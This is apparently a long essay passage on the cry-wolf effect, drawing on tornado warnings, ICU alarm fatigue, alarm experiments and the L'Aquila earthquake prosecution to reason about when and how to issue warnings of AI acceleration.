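### Where tornado warnings are often false, more people die

Tornado warnings are much more frequent than hurricane evacuations and leave people minutes to act. The strongest evidence that false alarms do harm comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009). The paper uses a regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, to test whether American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false.

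Simmons and Sutter found that a rise of one standard deviation in the local false alarm ratio (roughly the difference between an average area and a fairly high one) went with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more expected injuries. The result was similar whether they calculated the ratio over larger or smaller areas, or over longer or shorter periods. They also estimated that the fall in the national ratio over the years they studied had reduced deaths by 4–11%.

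However, Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe how people responded to warnings. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 households after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010, within about a month of each event, and asked what they had done. They compared the answers with each county's actual false alarm ratio over three years.

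People had little idea what share of warnings were false where they lived. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), about 65% rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2, though in most of these areas more than half of the warnings were false. This isn't very surprising, since the National Weather Service does not tell the public when a warning turns out to be false. After Trainor and colleagues adjusted for other factors, the actual false alarm ratio did not predict the perceived one.

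But where the actual ratio was higher, fewer people took any protective action and fewer took shelter. Where the ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds of acting were about 18% lower. If 60% of people act in one county, about 55% would act in a similar county with that higher ratio. Trainor and colleagues believed this was the first direct quantitative evidence of a link between false alarms and protective behaviour, and urged "significant caution" in interpreting it. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach gave an interview.

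In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) got a different answer using four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. On average, people estimated that 39% of local warnings were false, while the actual figure for their counties was about 87%. The estimates and actual rates were essentially uncorrelated. The actual rate also did not predict whether people had acted on a warning. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted.

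### Why the tornado studies disagree

The surveys by Lim and colleagues were large enough to detect an effect of the size that Trainor and colleagues had found earlier. The surveys' estimates pointed slightly in the opposite direction, with margins of error narrow enough to exclude an effect that large.

A better explanation is that the false alarm ratio is a poor measure in the places Lim and colleagues studied. About 30% of their respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning over five years had been false. The average respondent's county had received about 13 warnings in that time, so a single extra tornado could change its ratio by about eight points. Such large chance variation would make a real effect of false alarms hard to detect. Lim and colleagues also relied on people's memories of a past tornado, which could have happened much longer ago than the events in the earlier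 study.

Simmons and Sutter counted deaths, so their data doesn't rely on anyone's memory, but differences between places could still distort the result. Most American tornado deaths occur in the Southeast, partly because so many people there live in mobile homes. The region also has many weak, short-lived tornadoes, the kind that make forecasters worry about too many false alarms. A regression that adjusted poorly for housing would therefore attribute deaths caused by mobile homes to false alarms. Simmons and Sutter adjusted for factors such as tornado strength and warning length, but no such adjustment covers every difference between places.

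It's also hard to explain how a false alarm ratio that people don't notice can change what they do. Perhaps they react to false alarms without keeping count. A family that has sheltered in the bathroom on several evenings for nothing may be slower to go in next time, yet still tell an interviewer that false alarms are rare. Or the ratio may be a proxy for something else about the county. Trainor and colleagues accept that part of the causal explanation is missing.

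People in the surveys who perceived more false alarms acted more often, probably because they followed the weather more closely. Those who thought that warnings were more accurate were also more likely to act. People who follow the weather closely may notice the false alarms, appreciate the correct warnings and take shelter more often than those who don't. The result may not hold generally, since Lim and colleagues cite a 2017 survey of students in Nebraska in which those who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter.

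About 58% of the people in the southeastern surveys also said that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions. This finding deserves little weight because, according to the National Research Council, people's answers about what they would do in a hurricane have been extremely poor predictors of what they actually do.

A moderate cry-wolf effect for tornadoes seems more likely than not. Simmons and Sutter used casualty records, Trainor and colleagues used interviews, and both found that higher false-alarm ratios are associated with worse outcomes. But nobody can assign false alarms to counties at random, so these correlations may have other causes, and the southeastern surveys are serious evidence against the effect. Lim and colleagues concluded that forecasters who are undecided about a tornado warning should issue it.

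### What the Weather Service gave up

The National Weather Service has in practice moved the other way, putting more emphasis on avoiding false alarms since 2012. Lim and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Brooks and Correia that found the false alarm ratio fell, but so did the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned of and the time people had to react. The average lead time fell from 15 minutes in 2011 to eight in 2015, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. James Spann, a television meteorologist in Alabama, told the newspaper that the ratio had to come down and that "if we lose a little lead-time, I don't have any problem with that".

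It is doubtful that this saved lives. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and lead time affected casualties about equally, and concluded that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer to reduce false alarms. The Weather Service also gave up useful minutes of warning. In earlier research summarised by Black and Ashley (2011), deaths fell most with 10 to 15 minutes of warning. The benefit disappeared with longer lead times, possibly because people who waited a while without seeing a tornado decided that the warning was false.

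Forecasters who withhold warnings to protect their credibility may still lose it when they miss a tornado (the M in the threshold formula). *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) linked both false alarms and missed tornadoes to lower trust in the Weather Service, and lower trust to weaker intentions to respond to future warnings. Scientific American quotes a similar complaint from Berrien Moore, director of the National Weather Center at the University of Oklahoma, after forecasters failed to predict how quickly Tropical Storm Imelda would strengthen in 2019. He said people then treat forecasts as uncertain and do nothing.

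The Weather Service had earlier found a way to reduce unnecessary warnings other than demanding stronger evidence. Until 2007 it warned whole counties, though a tornado's path is very small compared with a county. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under these warnings, time worth $2.7 billion. In October 2007 the Weather Service began to draw warnings around the storm itself, which was expected to reduce the warned area by 70–75%. People at the far end of the county would no longer be warned, so they would not get a false alarm.

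Someone with evidence about AI can sometimes narrow a warning in the same way. If the evidence concerns one laboratory's next model, they can warn only that laboratory and its regulator, and save everyone else's attention for later warnings.

### Officials as the audience

Most of this research is about households, while a warning of AI acceleration mainly needs to prompt officials and executives to act. But the hurricane cases also incidentally show how officials respond. Officials ordered people out based on the forecasts for Elena, watched the storm go elsewhere, and ordered them out again two days after sending them home. The governor of South Carolina did much the same with Bertha and Fran. Neither false alarm seems to have made officials much slower to act.

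If anything, officials relied too much on the forecasters during Hurricane Elena. The National Research Council found it only a slight exaggeration to say that they ordered evacuations whenever, and only when, their area was under a hurricane warning. They tended to neglect the probabilities that would have let them judge the risk themselves, and many telephoned the National Hurricane Center for advice and approval.

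These officials had evacuation plans and the legal power to use them, and they knew that more hurricanes would come. A minister who hears that AI may be speeding up its own development probably has no such plan and may doubt that this can happen at all. It is encouraging that coastal officials were ready to act twice, but they relied on their preparations, and someone would first have to make similar preparations for AI.

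The number of warnings also matters. Any effect of false alarms in tornado country comes from many warnings, most of them false. A holder who warns only two or three times is closer to the hurricane cases, where a single false alarm did little measurable harm. The earlier threshold of 13.6% was calculated for a false alarm that lowers later response by 10 percentage points. Baker's comparison suggests a loss of about two points, which would cut K from 10 to 2 and the threshold to 6.9%. A loss of eight points would lower the threshold to 12%.

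Those figures are probably too low for AI. When a hurricane misses, people can see on television that it was real and hit somebody else, but when an AI warning proves false, an official may conclude that the danger was imaginary. Dow also found that people relied heavily on sources other than the governor, whereas officials have no outside source to confirm much of a laboratory's evidence. A false alarm that damages officials' opinion of the laboratory should therefore reduce their response to the next warning more than false alarms did in South Carolina.

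Near misses may reduce preparation without reducing trust. Suppose AI speeds up progress by less than officials were warned it would, and nothing terrible happens. The officials might agree that the warning was honest and reasonable, but still remember that AI sped up and everybody coped. By Dillon's account, that memory would make them less likely to prepare next time, even if they fully believed the next warning.

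## Alarm fatigue in hospitals and in laboratory experiments

The average county in the southeastern tornado surveys received about 13 warnings in five years, while a nurse with two intensive care patients can hear that many alarms in an hour. Hospitals are therefore a good place to see how people respond to constant false alarms, and laboratory experiments help explain why.

### Why intensive care monitors sound so often

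*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco over a month in 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes at each bed.

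Four nurse scientists then examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. Nobody checked the other 2.5 million alarms, so the share of all alarms that were false is unknown. Correct alarms often needed no response either. Of 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat.

A monitor sounds when a measurement stays outside a preset range for a few seconds. The range is the same for every patient unless a nurse changes it, even though people are in intensive care because their bodies are not working normally. A patient with a long-standing irregular heartbeat can set off the same alarm all day when nothing has changed. Other alarms are mistakes. For example, a patient brushing their teeth can trigger an alarm meant for cardiac arrest.

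Manufacturers accept many false alarms on purpose, according to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*. Presumably they expect more blame for a death that a monitor missed than for a noisy ward. Hospitals can make the problem worse. In San Francisco, the manufacturer's default settings showed a silent message for a fast or slow heartbeat, but the hospital had changed both to audible alarms. Each such choice may be reasonable by itself, but every added alarm takes attention away from the others, which is easy to overlook when adding one.

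In 2010 a patient at a well-known American hospital died after several alarms for a low heart rate, and nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. Drew and colleagues add that staff sometimes silence alarms without checking the patient, or disable them permanently.

Most researchers accept that more alarms cause more alarm fatigue, but *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that there is little evidence on how strong the relationship is and no agreement on how to measure fatigue.

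### Attempts to reduce the number

Hospitals have tried fitting alarm limits to each patient, training nurses, writing alarm procedures and improving sensors. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviewed nine studies published between 2021 and 2025. In one, staff adjusted the limits for heart rate and breathing rate by about 15%, and alarms that needed no action fell by up to 43%. In another, fitting the limits to each patient led to more alarms. The review also cites a meta-analysis, which combined the results of earlier studies and found only a small overall effect on the number of alarms.

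Few of the nine studies measured whether patients did better. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 publications on alarms and noise, and the evidence in them was similarly limited. The benefits varied, and there was little direct evidence that staff watched patients more effectively or that improvements lasted. Programmes that combined several measures had not been shown to work better than single measures.

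Without data on patients, a 43% reduction in alarms could be a great improvement or a mistake. Widening the limits reduces alarms, but it may also silence some that a patient needed. American tornado forecasters similarly reduced their false alarms but missed more tornadoes.

### How people respond to an unreliable alarm

Experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from everything else that happens on a ward. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz argued in 1984 that announcing a threat and then cancelling it makes the next announcement less credible. Later experiments tested how people's responses depend on the share of alarms that are correct.

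Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, describe two of these experiments, both from 1995. Getty and colleagues found that people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were correct, but slowly when only 25% were. Bliss and colleagues used alarms that were correct 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most participants roughly matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, which is known as probability matching. Only about 10% responded to every alarm when most were correct, or to none when most were false.

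Probability matching leads to more errors, even though it feels like a sensible compromise. Suppose 75% of alarms are correct and nobody can tell which ones. Someone who responds to all of them is right 75% of the time, while someone who responds to a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), because most of the alarms they skip are real.

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants in total. In the first, 56 students worked in a simulated control room at a chemical plant. A red light meant that a passing container of product was probably faulty, and a green light meant that it was probably fine. The students had five seconds to decide whether to send each container back, while doing mental arithmetic for points.

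The alarm always caught 80% of faulty containers and went off for 40% of good ones. Groups differed only in the share of containers that were faulty. When about 5% were faulty, a red light was correct 10% of the time, and when about 82% were faulty, it was correct 90% of the time. Other groups had alarms that were correct 30%, 50% or 70% of the time. All participants practised with feedback and then saw the exact figures.

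Of the 35 students whose alarms were correct half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, another 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to all. When 70% or 90% of alarms were correct, 16 of 21 students responded to nearly every one. Students' responses to the same detector therefore depended on how common faults were. The indicator in the earlier table, whose warnings were correct 27% of the time, would be in the range where many of these students stopped responding.

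However, the students who ignored their alarms had good reason to. They lost the same number of points for missing a fault as for sending back a good container, so when most alarms were false, ignoring all of them gave the most correct decisions and left more time for arithmetic. In intensive care, a missed emergency is far worse than an unnecessary trip to the bedside, so by the cost-loss rule, even an alarm that is correct only 10% of the time can deserve a response. The experiment shows how readily people stop responding to alarms, but they might be less ready to do so if lives were at stake.

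### Letting people check

In the second experiment, 80 new participants could look at accurate data on a container before deciding. Each check took about eight seconds, during which participants could not do arithmetic. Manzey and colleagues expected people with the least reliable alarms to ignore the alarms anyway, since nine checks in ten would show nothing wrong.

Instead, they checked almost all of them. Among the 32 people whose alarms were correct 10% or 30% of the time, only two ignored more than half in the second round, and nobody ignored more than 90%. People with the least accurate alarm made the best decisions after an alarm and were right 98% of the time. People whose alarms were correct 90% of the time were right only 87% of the time, because they often trusted a red light without checking it.

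Because of all this checking, participants in the groups whose alarms were correct half the time or less completed an average of about 61 arithmetic tasks, down from 75 in the first experiment. Many participants accepted a 10% chance of sending back a good container, but few accepted a 10% chance of missing a faulty one, although both mistakes lost them the same number of points.

The third experiment nearly doubled the time needed for a check, to about 14 seconds, and people checked only slightly less. But when the fourth experiment added another task, people whose alarms were correct 10% of the time went back to ignoring most of them. When 30% of alarms were correct, checking was still the most common response. People seem willing to put up with a very unreliable alarm if they can check whether it is right and aren't too busy to do so.

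### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance, acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, staying calm when it is silent. False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, because they make an alarm less informative, while misses should mainly reduce reliance, because they make silence less reassuring.

The results of Manzey and colleagues fit this account. In the first experiment, the three groups with the fewest misses almost never intervened when the light was green, whether 50% or 90% of their alarms were false. Some other studies have found that false alarms also weaken reliance, so the effects of false alarms and misses may not be completely separate.

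Reliance on all-clear signals may also be easier to damage than trust in warnings. When people in the second experiment could check the green lights, they checked almost none when 98% were correct, but about 40% when 93% were correct. If an evaluator reports no sign of AI acceleration and is wrong, hardly anyone may therefore believe its next reassurance, even if people still listen to its warnings.

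### Too many warnings or too few

Warnings about a dangerous season are closer to a warning about AI than a red light that comes on every few seconds is. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (2023), Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel ran an online experiment with 2,000 people in Britain to test whether false alarms or missed alarms do more to change later responses. Participants started each of ten seasons with 500 points, saw a forecast and stated how much they would pay for protection. Without protection, they would lose all their points in an extreme season.

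For nine seasons, one group received accurate probabilities. A second group's forecasts often exaggerated the risk, so 48% of seasons had a false alarm, compared with 13% in the accurate group. A third group's forecasts often understated the risk, and 47% of seasons had a miss. In the tenth season, everyone received an accurate forecast. The table shows the average number of points they would then pay.

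| Earlier forecasts | After a warning | After no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 | 170 |
| Prone to false alarms | 305 | 170 |
| Prone to misses | 349 | 202 |

The false alarms produced a small cry-wolf effect. People who had seen them would pay about 8% less for protection after a warning than the accurate group, and the same amount when there was no warning. Misses had a larger effect, with people willing to pay 19% more when there was no warning. People who had seen misses would also pay slightly more after a warning, probably because they had learned from the forecasts that the danger was usually worse than stated.

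That last result conflicts with the survey by Ripberger and colleagues, which linked missed tornadoes to lower trust and weaker intentions to respond. People in the experiment could learn only from the forecasts and outcomes they saw, while the public may conclude that a weather service is incompetent and stop listening. A holder shouldn't count on a miss making its next warning more persuasive.

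The false-alarm group had seen about three more false alarms than the accurate group, so each one lowered payment by about 2.5%. If willingness to pay is a fair guide to the chance of acting (it may not be), K in the earlier example would be about 2.5 instead of 10, and the warning threshold would be 7.3% instead of 13.6%. This penalty is surprisingly small, since the forecasts were badly wrong and not just unlucky, often giving a risk of 60–85% when the true risk was 15–40%.

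Hembach-Stunden and colleagues also found that false alarms in the first three seasons reduced payments about as much as more recent ones, whereas recent misses affected them more than early ones. But the experiment took only about ten minutes, so it can't show whether officials would remember a false alarm a year later. The probability stated in the final forecast affected payments more than the record of errors did. Even people who had seen many false alarms would pay more when the stated risk was higher.

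### Why people choose oversensitive alarms

*Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026) tested whether people demand fewer false alarms from the start, in an experiment with 207 participants in Arkansas. Each participant risked losing $20 if the computer drew a black ball, and could pay $5 for protection. They also stated how much they would pay for a hint about the ball's colour, knowing how often the hint would give a false alarm or miss a black ball.

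When an event is rare, an alarm that never misses it can be worth less than one that misses it half the time. Suppose the chance of a black ball is 10%, a black ball loses $20 for anyone without protection, and protection costs $5. Someone who never buys protection loses $2 on average. One hint never misses a black ball but gives a false alarm for half the white ones. Anyone who follows it buys protection 55% of the time, at an average cost of $2.75, which is more than they would lose by never buying it. A second hint never gives a false alarm but misses half the black balls. Following it costs an average of 25 cents for protection and $1 in losses, which is 75 cents less than never buying protection.

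Participants didn't allow for this enough. When the chance of a black ball was 10% or 20%, they offered an average of about 61 cents too much for hints that gave false alarms but no misses. Ugarov and colleagues think many people failed to distinguish false alarms from misses. About a third said they based their protection choices on how many of the possible sources of the hint were dishonest, or on whether any were, without considering which way those sources would mislead them.

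Ugarov and colleagues suggest that people may choose an oversensitive alarm and later ignore it because it keeps going off. They didn't follow anyone long enough to test this, but they cite the Deepwater Horizon oil rig as an example of the danger. Before the rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, someone had switched off its general alarm so that false alarms would not wake people at night.

### Which AI alerts are like hospital alarms

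Automated monitors inside AI laboratories could easily cause alarm fatigue. Suppose a laboratory checks 20 indicators of AI acceleration every week, and each has a false alarm rate of 5%. Staff will get about one false alarm a week even if nothing is happening. If each team adds an indicator that seems useful by itself, the number of false alarms grows much as it does in a hospital. Notifying a regulator whenever a model passes some test score could have the same effect. A regulator that writes the rules before receiving any notices may well ask for too many, like the people who overpaid for hints.

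The experiments suggest that people who receive these alerts should have a quick way to check them and enough time to do so. A laboratory could also combine its indicators and alert senior staff only when several show a change, though it would have to measure how many real changes this stricter rule misses.

Public warnings from METR or the UK AI Security Institute are too rare to cause alarm fatigue, so the hospital evidence is a poor reason for a holder to delay its first warning. The audience also doesn't know how often the holder is right, whereas the students in the control room had exact figures.

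The benefit of checking probably carries over to warnings about AI, though less strongly. Anthropic's redactions left readers of METR's report in a position closer to that of people in the first experiment, who could only accept an alarm or ignore it. Letting a few trusted outsiders see the evidence would bring readers closer to the second experiment, where people could check. But checking a container took eight seconds and gave a definite answer, while METR's work at Anthropic took 11 weeks and still left a wide range of estimates. Ministers are also busy, and heavy workloads made people in the fourth experiment start ignoring alarms again. A government that wants to check warnings about AI will need staff with time set aside for this before the first warning arrives.

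## The L'Aquila earthquake and the prosecution of its experts

People with worrying evidence can warn others, say nothing, or reassure them. In 2009, after months of small earthquakes had frightened the Italian city of L'Aquila, a senior official told residents that there was no danger. Six days later a large earthquake killed 309 people. A court later sentenced the official and six experts to prison. Many scientists abroad took this to be punishment for failing to predict the earthquake, which was not the charge.

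### A meeting to calm the public

In January 2009, small earthquakes became more frequent around L'Aquila, the capital of the Abruzzo region in central Italy, and some schools evacuated. *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, 2013) describes what followed. Thomas Jordan, an American seismologist, chaired the international commission that reviewed earthquake forecasting for Italy after the disaster.

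From February, a local laboratory technician, Gioacchino Giuliani, issued a series of earthquake predictions based on radon gas that he measured with detectors of his own design. His method had no official standing, but the media covered his predictions widely and some people left their towns. At least two of the predictions were false alarms. Jordan knows of no hard evidence that Giuliani gave the public or the authorities a valid prediction of the earthquake that occurred.

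Government scientists replied that nobody had a proven way to predict earthquakes, that swarms of small ones were common in the area, and that a larger one was still improbable. They were right, but people stayed worried. On 30 March a magnitude 4.1 tremor struck, after earlier ones had reached only about 2.5, according to Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed*. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, called the department's scientific advisory panel, the Major Risks Commission, to a meeting in L'Aquila the next day.

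In a phone call that investigators had wiretapped, Bertolaso told a local official that he was calling in the experts because "we want to reassure the public", and that the meeting was "more of a media operation". He said the experts would explain that a hundred magnitude-4 tremors were better than silence, because they released energy and the damaging earthquake would then never come.

At a short meeting on 31 March, the experts concluded that there was no reason to consider a series of small tremors "a sure predictor of a strong event". According to draft minutes quoted by Blitz Quotidiano, Daniela Stati, the regional official responsible for civil protection, thanked the experts for statements that would allow her to reassure people through the media.

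Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, had recorded a television interview a few hours before the meeting. In it, he said scientists had told him "there is no danger because there is an ongoing discharge of energy", according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. The interview aired after the meeting, so viewers could easily mistake it for the experts' conclusion.

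Shortly before 11 p.m. on 5 April, a magnitude-3.9 tremor shook the city. People in this part of Italy customarily go outdoors after a strong tremor, and Vincenzo Vittorini discussed with his wife and nine-year-old daughter whether to spend the night outside. He remembered hearing from the authorities that each tremor made a large earthquake less likely, and persuaded them to stay inside. A few hours later the magnitude-6.3 earthquake brought down their building, killing his wife, his daughter and five other people.

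### The charge

Prosecutors obtained indictments against De Bernardinis and the six experts in June 2010. Scientific societies around the world protested. The president of the Seismological Society of America wrote that it was wrong to prosecute scientists "for failing to achieve an earthquake prediction", which nobody can do.

Prosecutors had instead accused the seven men of assessing the risk badly and falsely reassuring the public, as Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, points out. Jordan quotes court documents that call the assessment "generic and ineffective" and the information "incomplete, imprecise, and contradictory". The formal charge, in the Tribunale di L'Aquila's *Motivazione* (2012), was manslaughter and negligent injury through negligent cooperation with one another. Prosecutors therefore treated the assessment and the reassurance as the work of the whole group,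 even though only some of its members had spoken to the press.

The manslaughter charges covered the deaths of 29 people who, prosecutors said, would have gone outside that night if nobody had reassured them. On 22 October 2012, after a 13-month trial, Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven men and sentenced each to six years, two more than prosecutors had requested. In his written reasons, which ran to more than 900 pages, Billi said their "conscious and uncritical" participation in Bertolaso's media operation made their guilt worse. He treated the reassurance as an effect of their conduct, not as part of the conduct charged. On this view, an expert could be guilty without having said anything reassuring, if his superficial analysis led the public to feel safe.

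### Why one conviction survived

On 10 November 2014, three appeal judges cleared the six experts and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. They convicted him over 13 of the deaths and acquitted him over the other 16. Some first-day reports wrongly said the court had cleared all seven men.

The experts' lawyers had argued that nobody had proved a clear causal link between the meeting and what residents did, that the experts could not be held responsible for De Bernardinis's statements, and that their own scientific opinions were correct. One of the six, Giulio Selvaggi, told the court that he had shown the meeting a map with L'Aquila in purple, the colour for the highest hazard.

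Causation was hard to prove because the earthquake killed people who had decided for themselves to stay indoors. Italian lawyers call the issue psychological causation, which Crispi (2018) describes as a link between one person's conduct and what another person does under its psychological influence. Proving it means establishing what someone who died would have done without hearing the reassurance.

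De Bernardinis made a false statement on television, and residents who heard it abandoned a precaution they usually took. Eos reports that the interview helped prosecutors link his actions to the victims' behaviour. They presumably had better evidence for some victims than for others, which may explain why the judges divided the 29 deaths. To link the other experts to the deaths, prosecutors also had to show that the experts' views had reached residents. They pointed to a press conference that De Bernardinis and Franco Barberi, the commission's acting president, gave after the meeting.

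Romolo Como, who led the prosecution on appeal, called it "simplistic" to make De Bernardinis and his department responsible for all public communication. He had a point. Stati had thanked the experts for helping her reassure people, so at least some of them could have guessed how officials would use their words. Still, someone who fails to prevent a false statement is much less directly responsible for it than the person who makes it. Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey told Physics World that the result seemed "an appropriate criminal outcome", but added that seismologists must take responsibility for how their information reaches the public.

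On 20 November 2015 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases, rejected all appeals against the six acquittals, according to INGV, the national geophysics institute. The court also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction (Physics Today, *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case*, 2015).

The court published its reasons the following March. The legal scholar Domenico Notaro analyses them in a round table by Amato, Amato and colleagues (2017), *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico*. According to Notaro, the court agreed that the commission's work had been substantially correct. It also retreated from its 2010 judgment about a deadly landslide at Sarno, which had expected officials to plan for the most destructive event they could imagine. Notaro welcomes the change but doubts that it is enough, because officials still have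 a reason to guard against anything they can't rule out if courts can base findings of negligence on uncertain science.

### Who pays when people stay indoors

Civil courts have since reached very different conclusions about people who stayed inside. One court in L'Aquila ordered the Prime Minister's office to pay €8 million to 30 claimants because of De Bernardinis's reassurances, according to L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake, government sentenced to compensate the victims' families*. The judge held that the office had a duty to supervise him. Because the claimants had not taken part in the criminal trial, the judge also had to examine whether his words had affected what happened in their cases.

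In October 2022, a judge ruled on a six-storey building whose collapse had killed 29 people. She assigned 40% of the blame to the builder's side, 15% to each of two ministries that had failed to oversee construction, and 30% to the victims. According to 95047.it's *Terremoto L'Aquila, sentenza shock*, she blamed the victims because it was "incautious" to stay in bed after two tremors that everybody knew about. ANSA's *Shock after L'Aquila quake civil ruling blames victims* (2022) reports that Maria Grazia Piccinini, a lawyer whose daughter Ilaria died there, found the ruling especially surprising because experts had played down people's fears before the earthquake.

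In July 2024 the Court of Appeal in L'Aquila upheld a decision that the Prime Minister's office was not responsible for the deaths of seven students, according to Il Sussidiario's *Sentenza choc terremoto L'Aquila*. The judges attributed the deaths to the students' own choices and ordered their families to pay almost €14,000 in legal costs, L'Unione Sarda reports.

Each claimant has to prove that a reassurance changed what a particular person did, so these rulings are less contradictory than they look. But few victims left evidence of why they stayed indoors. People who believe a false reassurance can therefore be harmed and also blamed for the harm. In February 2026, L'Aquila's city council voted unanimously to support a law compensating victims' families, after similar proposals had failed for years, according to Giornale di Brescia's *Indennizzi a familiari vittime sisma, Consiglio comunale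 L'Aquila dice sì*.

### A hundred times more likely, and still unlikely

Jordan estimates that the swarm had raised the probability of a large earthquake significantly, perhaps to 100 times its long-term average. But he also writes that, on what scientists could have known a week before the earthquake, a false alarm was more than 100 times as probable as a miss. If p is the probability of a large earthquake, an alarm proves false with probability 1 − p and silence proves a miss with probability p. So

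(1 − p) / p > 100

which means that p was below 1%. If the swarm had raised it 100-fold, the usual probability for a period of the same length was below 0.01%, or one in 10,000. The danger had increased enormously and there was still a better than 99% chance that nothing would happen. This is typical of earthquakes. The probability of a large one can rise or fall by orders of magnitude but usually stays below 1% a day, according to the international commission's full report, Jordan, Chen and colleagues (2011), *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*.

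Seismologists disagree about what anyone should have done about such a small probability. Jordan thinks the authorities should have emphasised the increase and told people how to prepare. The Pacific Northwest Seismic Network's commentary *Keystone Cops Italy prosecutes seismologists for failure to predict deadly quake* argues that the risk on the night of the earthquake was below 1 in 100,000, even in L'Aquila's weakest class of building. It argues that "sitting tight was a good recommendation" and that the danger was 100 to 1,000 times too low to justify an evacuation.

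The commentary is probably right that officials should not have evacuated the city. At a probability below 1%, the cost-loss rule supports an action only if it costs less than a hundredth of the loss it would prevent, and evacuating a whole city for weeks would probably not meet that test. But the calculation is different for a family deciding whether to spend one night in the car. Suppose each person's chance of dying indoors that night was 1 in 100,000 and we value a life at €5 million. Avoiding the risk is then worth €50 per person. Some people would pay €50 to sleep in a warm bed and others would not, so either choice is reasonable.

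Residents already had an easy precaution of their own, which was to go outside. Officials therefore didn't need to order anyone out, but they had no good reason to discourage people from going either. The reassurance persuaded some residents to stay inside.

### How a yes-or-no question led to a denial

Because Giuliani had predicted an earthquake, people wanted to know whether one would come. Jordan writes that this trapped the authorities into addressing a yes-or-no question. "Yes" would have been wrong more than 99% of the time, but nobody had the evidence to say "no". A truthful answer was "probably not, but it is much more likely than usual", which wouldn't have settled the question and would have done little to calm anybody.

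The experts were responding to Giuliani. They denied that small tremors were a sure sign of a large earthquake, which is different from saying that small tremors are a sign of safety. Eos reports that their main conclusion was that a major earthquake was unlikely but could not be excluded. According to Physics World, however, they reportedly concluded that a swarm did not increase the risk at all. The public heard De Bernardinis say that there was no danger.

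His reason was also wrong. Each step in magnitude represents about 32 times as much energy, so a magnitude-6.3 earthquake releases about 2,800 times as much as a magnitude-4 tremor. Bertolaso's hundred tremors would have released less than 4% of the energy of the earthquake that struck L'Aquila. Earthquakes also tend to trigger other earthquakes, so a swarm is a reason to worry slightly more. But the idea that small tremors release pressure is easy to understand, and it gave people a reason to accept what the officials wanted them to believe.

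Jordan calls the result an "anti-alarm" because people widely took the officials to mean that a large earthquake would not happen. A correct but incomplete scientific statement had become false as people who wanted to calm the public passed it on.

### What the international commission proposed

The Italian government appointed the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting for Civil Protection, a group of ten scientists from nine countries, to review earthquake forecasting. The commission published its findings in *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* on 2 October 2009, less than six months after the earthquake. The report distinguishes between a prediction, which states that an earthquake will or will not happen in a given place, period and magnitude range, and a forecast, which gives a probability. The commission found no reliable way to make short-term predictions of large earthquakes,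 and recommended that Italy use forecasts.

The commission wanted the Civil Protection Department to publish probabilities all the time, including when the danger was low. People would then know what an ordinary week looked like and could recognise an unusual one. Jordan adds that agencies should not introduce a new type of information during a crisis, when people are least able to learn how to read it.

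The forecasts would come from models that scientists had tested on past earthquakes and kept testing on new ones. To pass, a model has to be well calibrated and do better than a simple long-term average. Radon and other supposed warning signs had never passed such tests. Researchers tended to publish cases where a signal came before an earthquake, and often had no record of how frequently the same signal appeared without one. Without that record, nobody could calculate a false alarm rate.

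Officials would also decide in advance which probabilities should trigger which actions, after comparing costs and benefits. Scientists would supply the probabilities, with help from an independent expert panel. If Italy had worked this way in 2009, a 100-fold rise in probability might have led to advice about weak buildings without anyone having to say whether an earthquake was coming. Italy later built a forecasting system, which researchers have tested against ten years of earthquakes.

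The commission recognised some of the proposals' weaknesses, admitting that there was no formal method for turning low earthquake probabilities into actions. Jordan wrote that nobody had convincingly shown that short-term forecasts protect people better than long-term hazard maps alone. Other seismologists doubted the probabilistic approach itself, because probabilistic hazard assessments had performed poorly in most of the recent destructive earthquakes.

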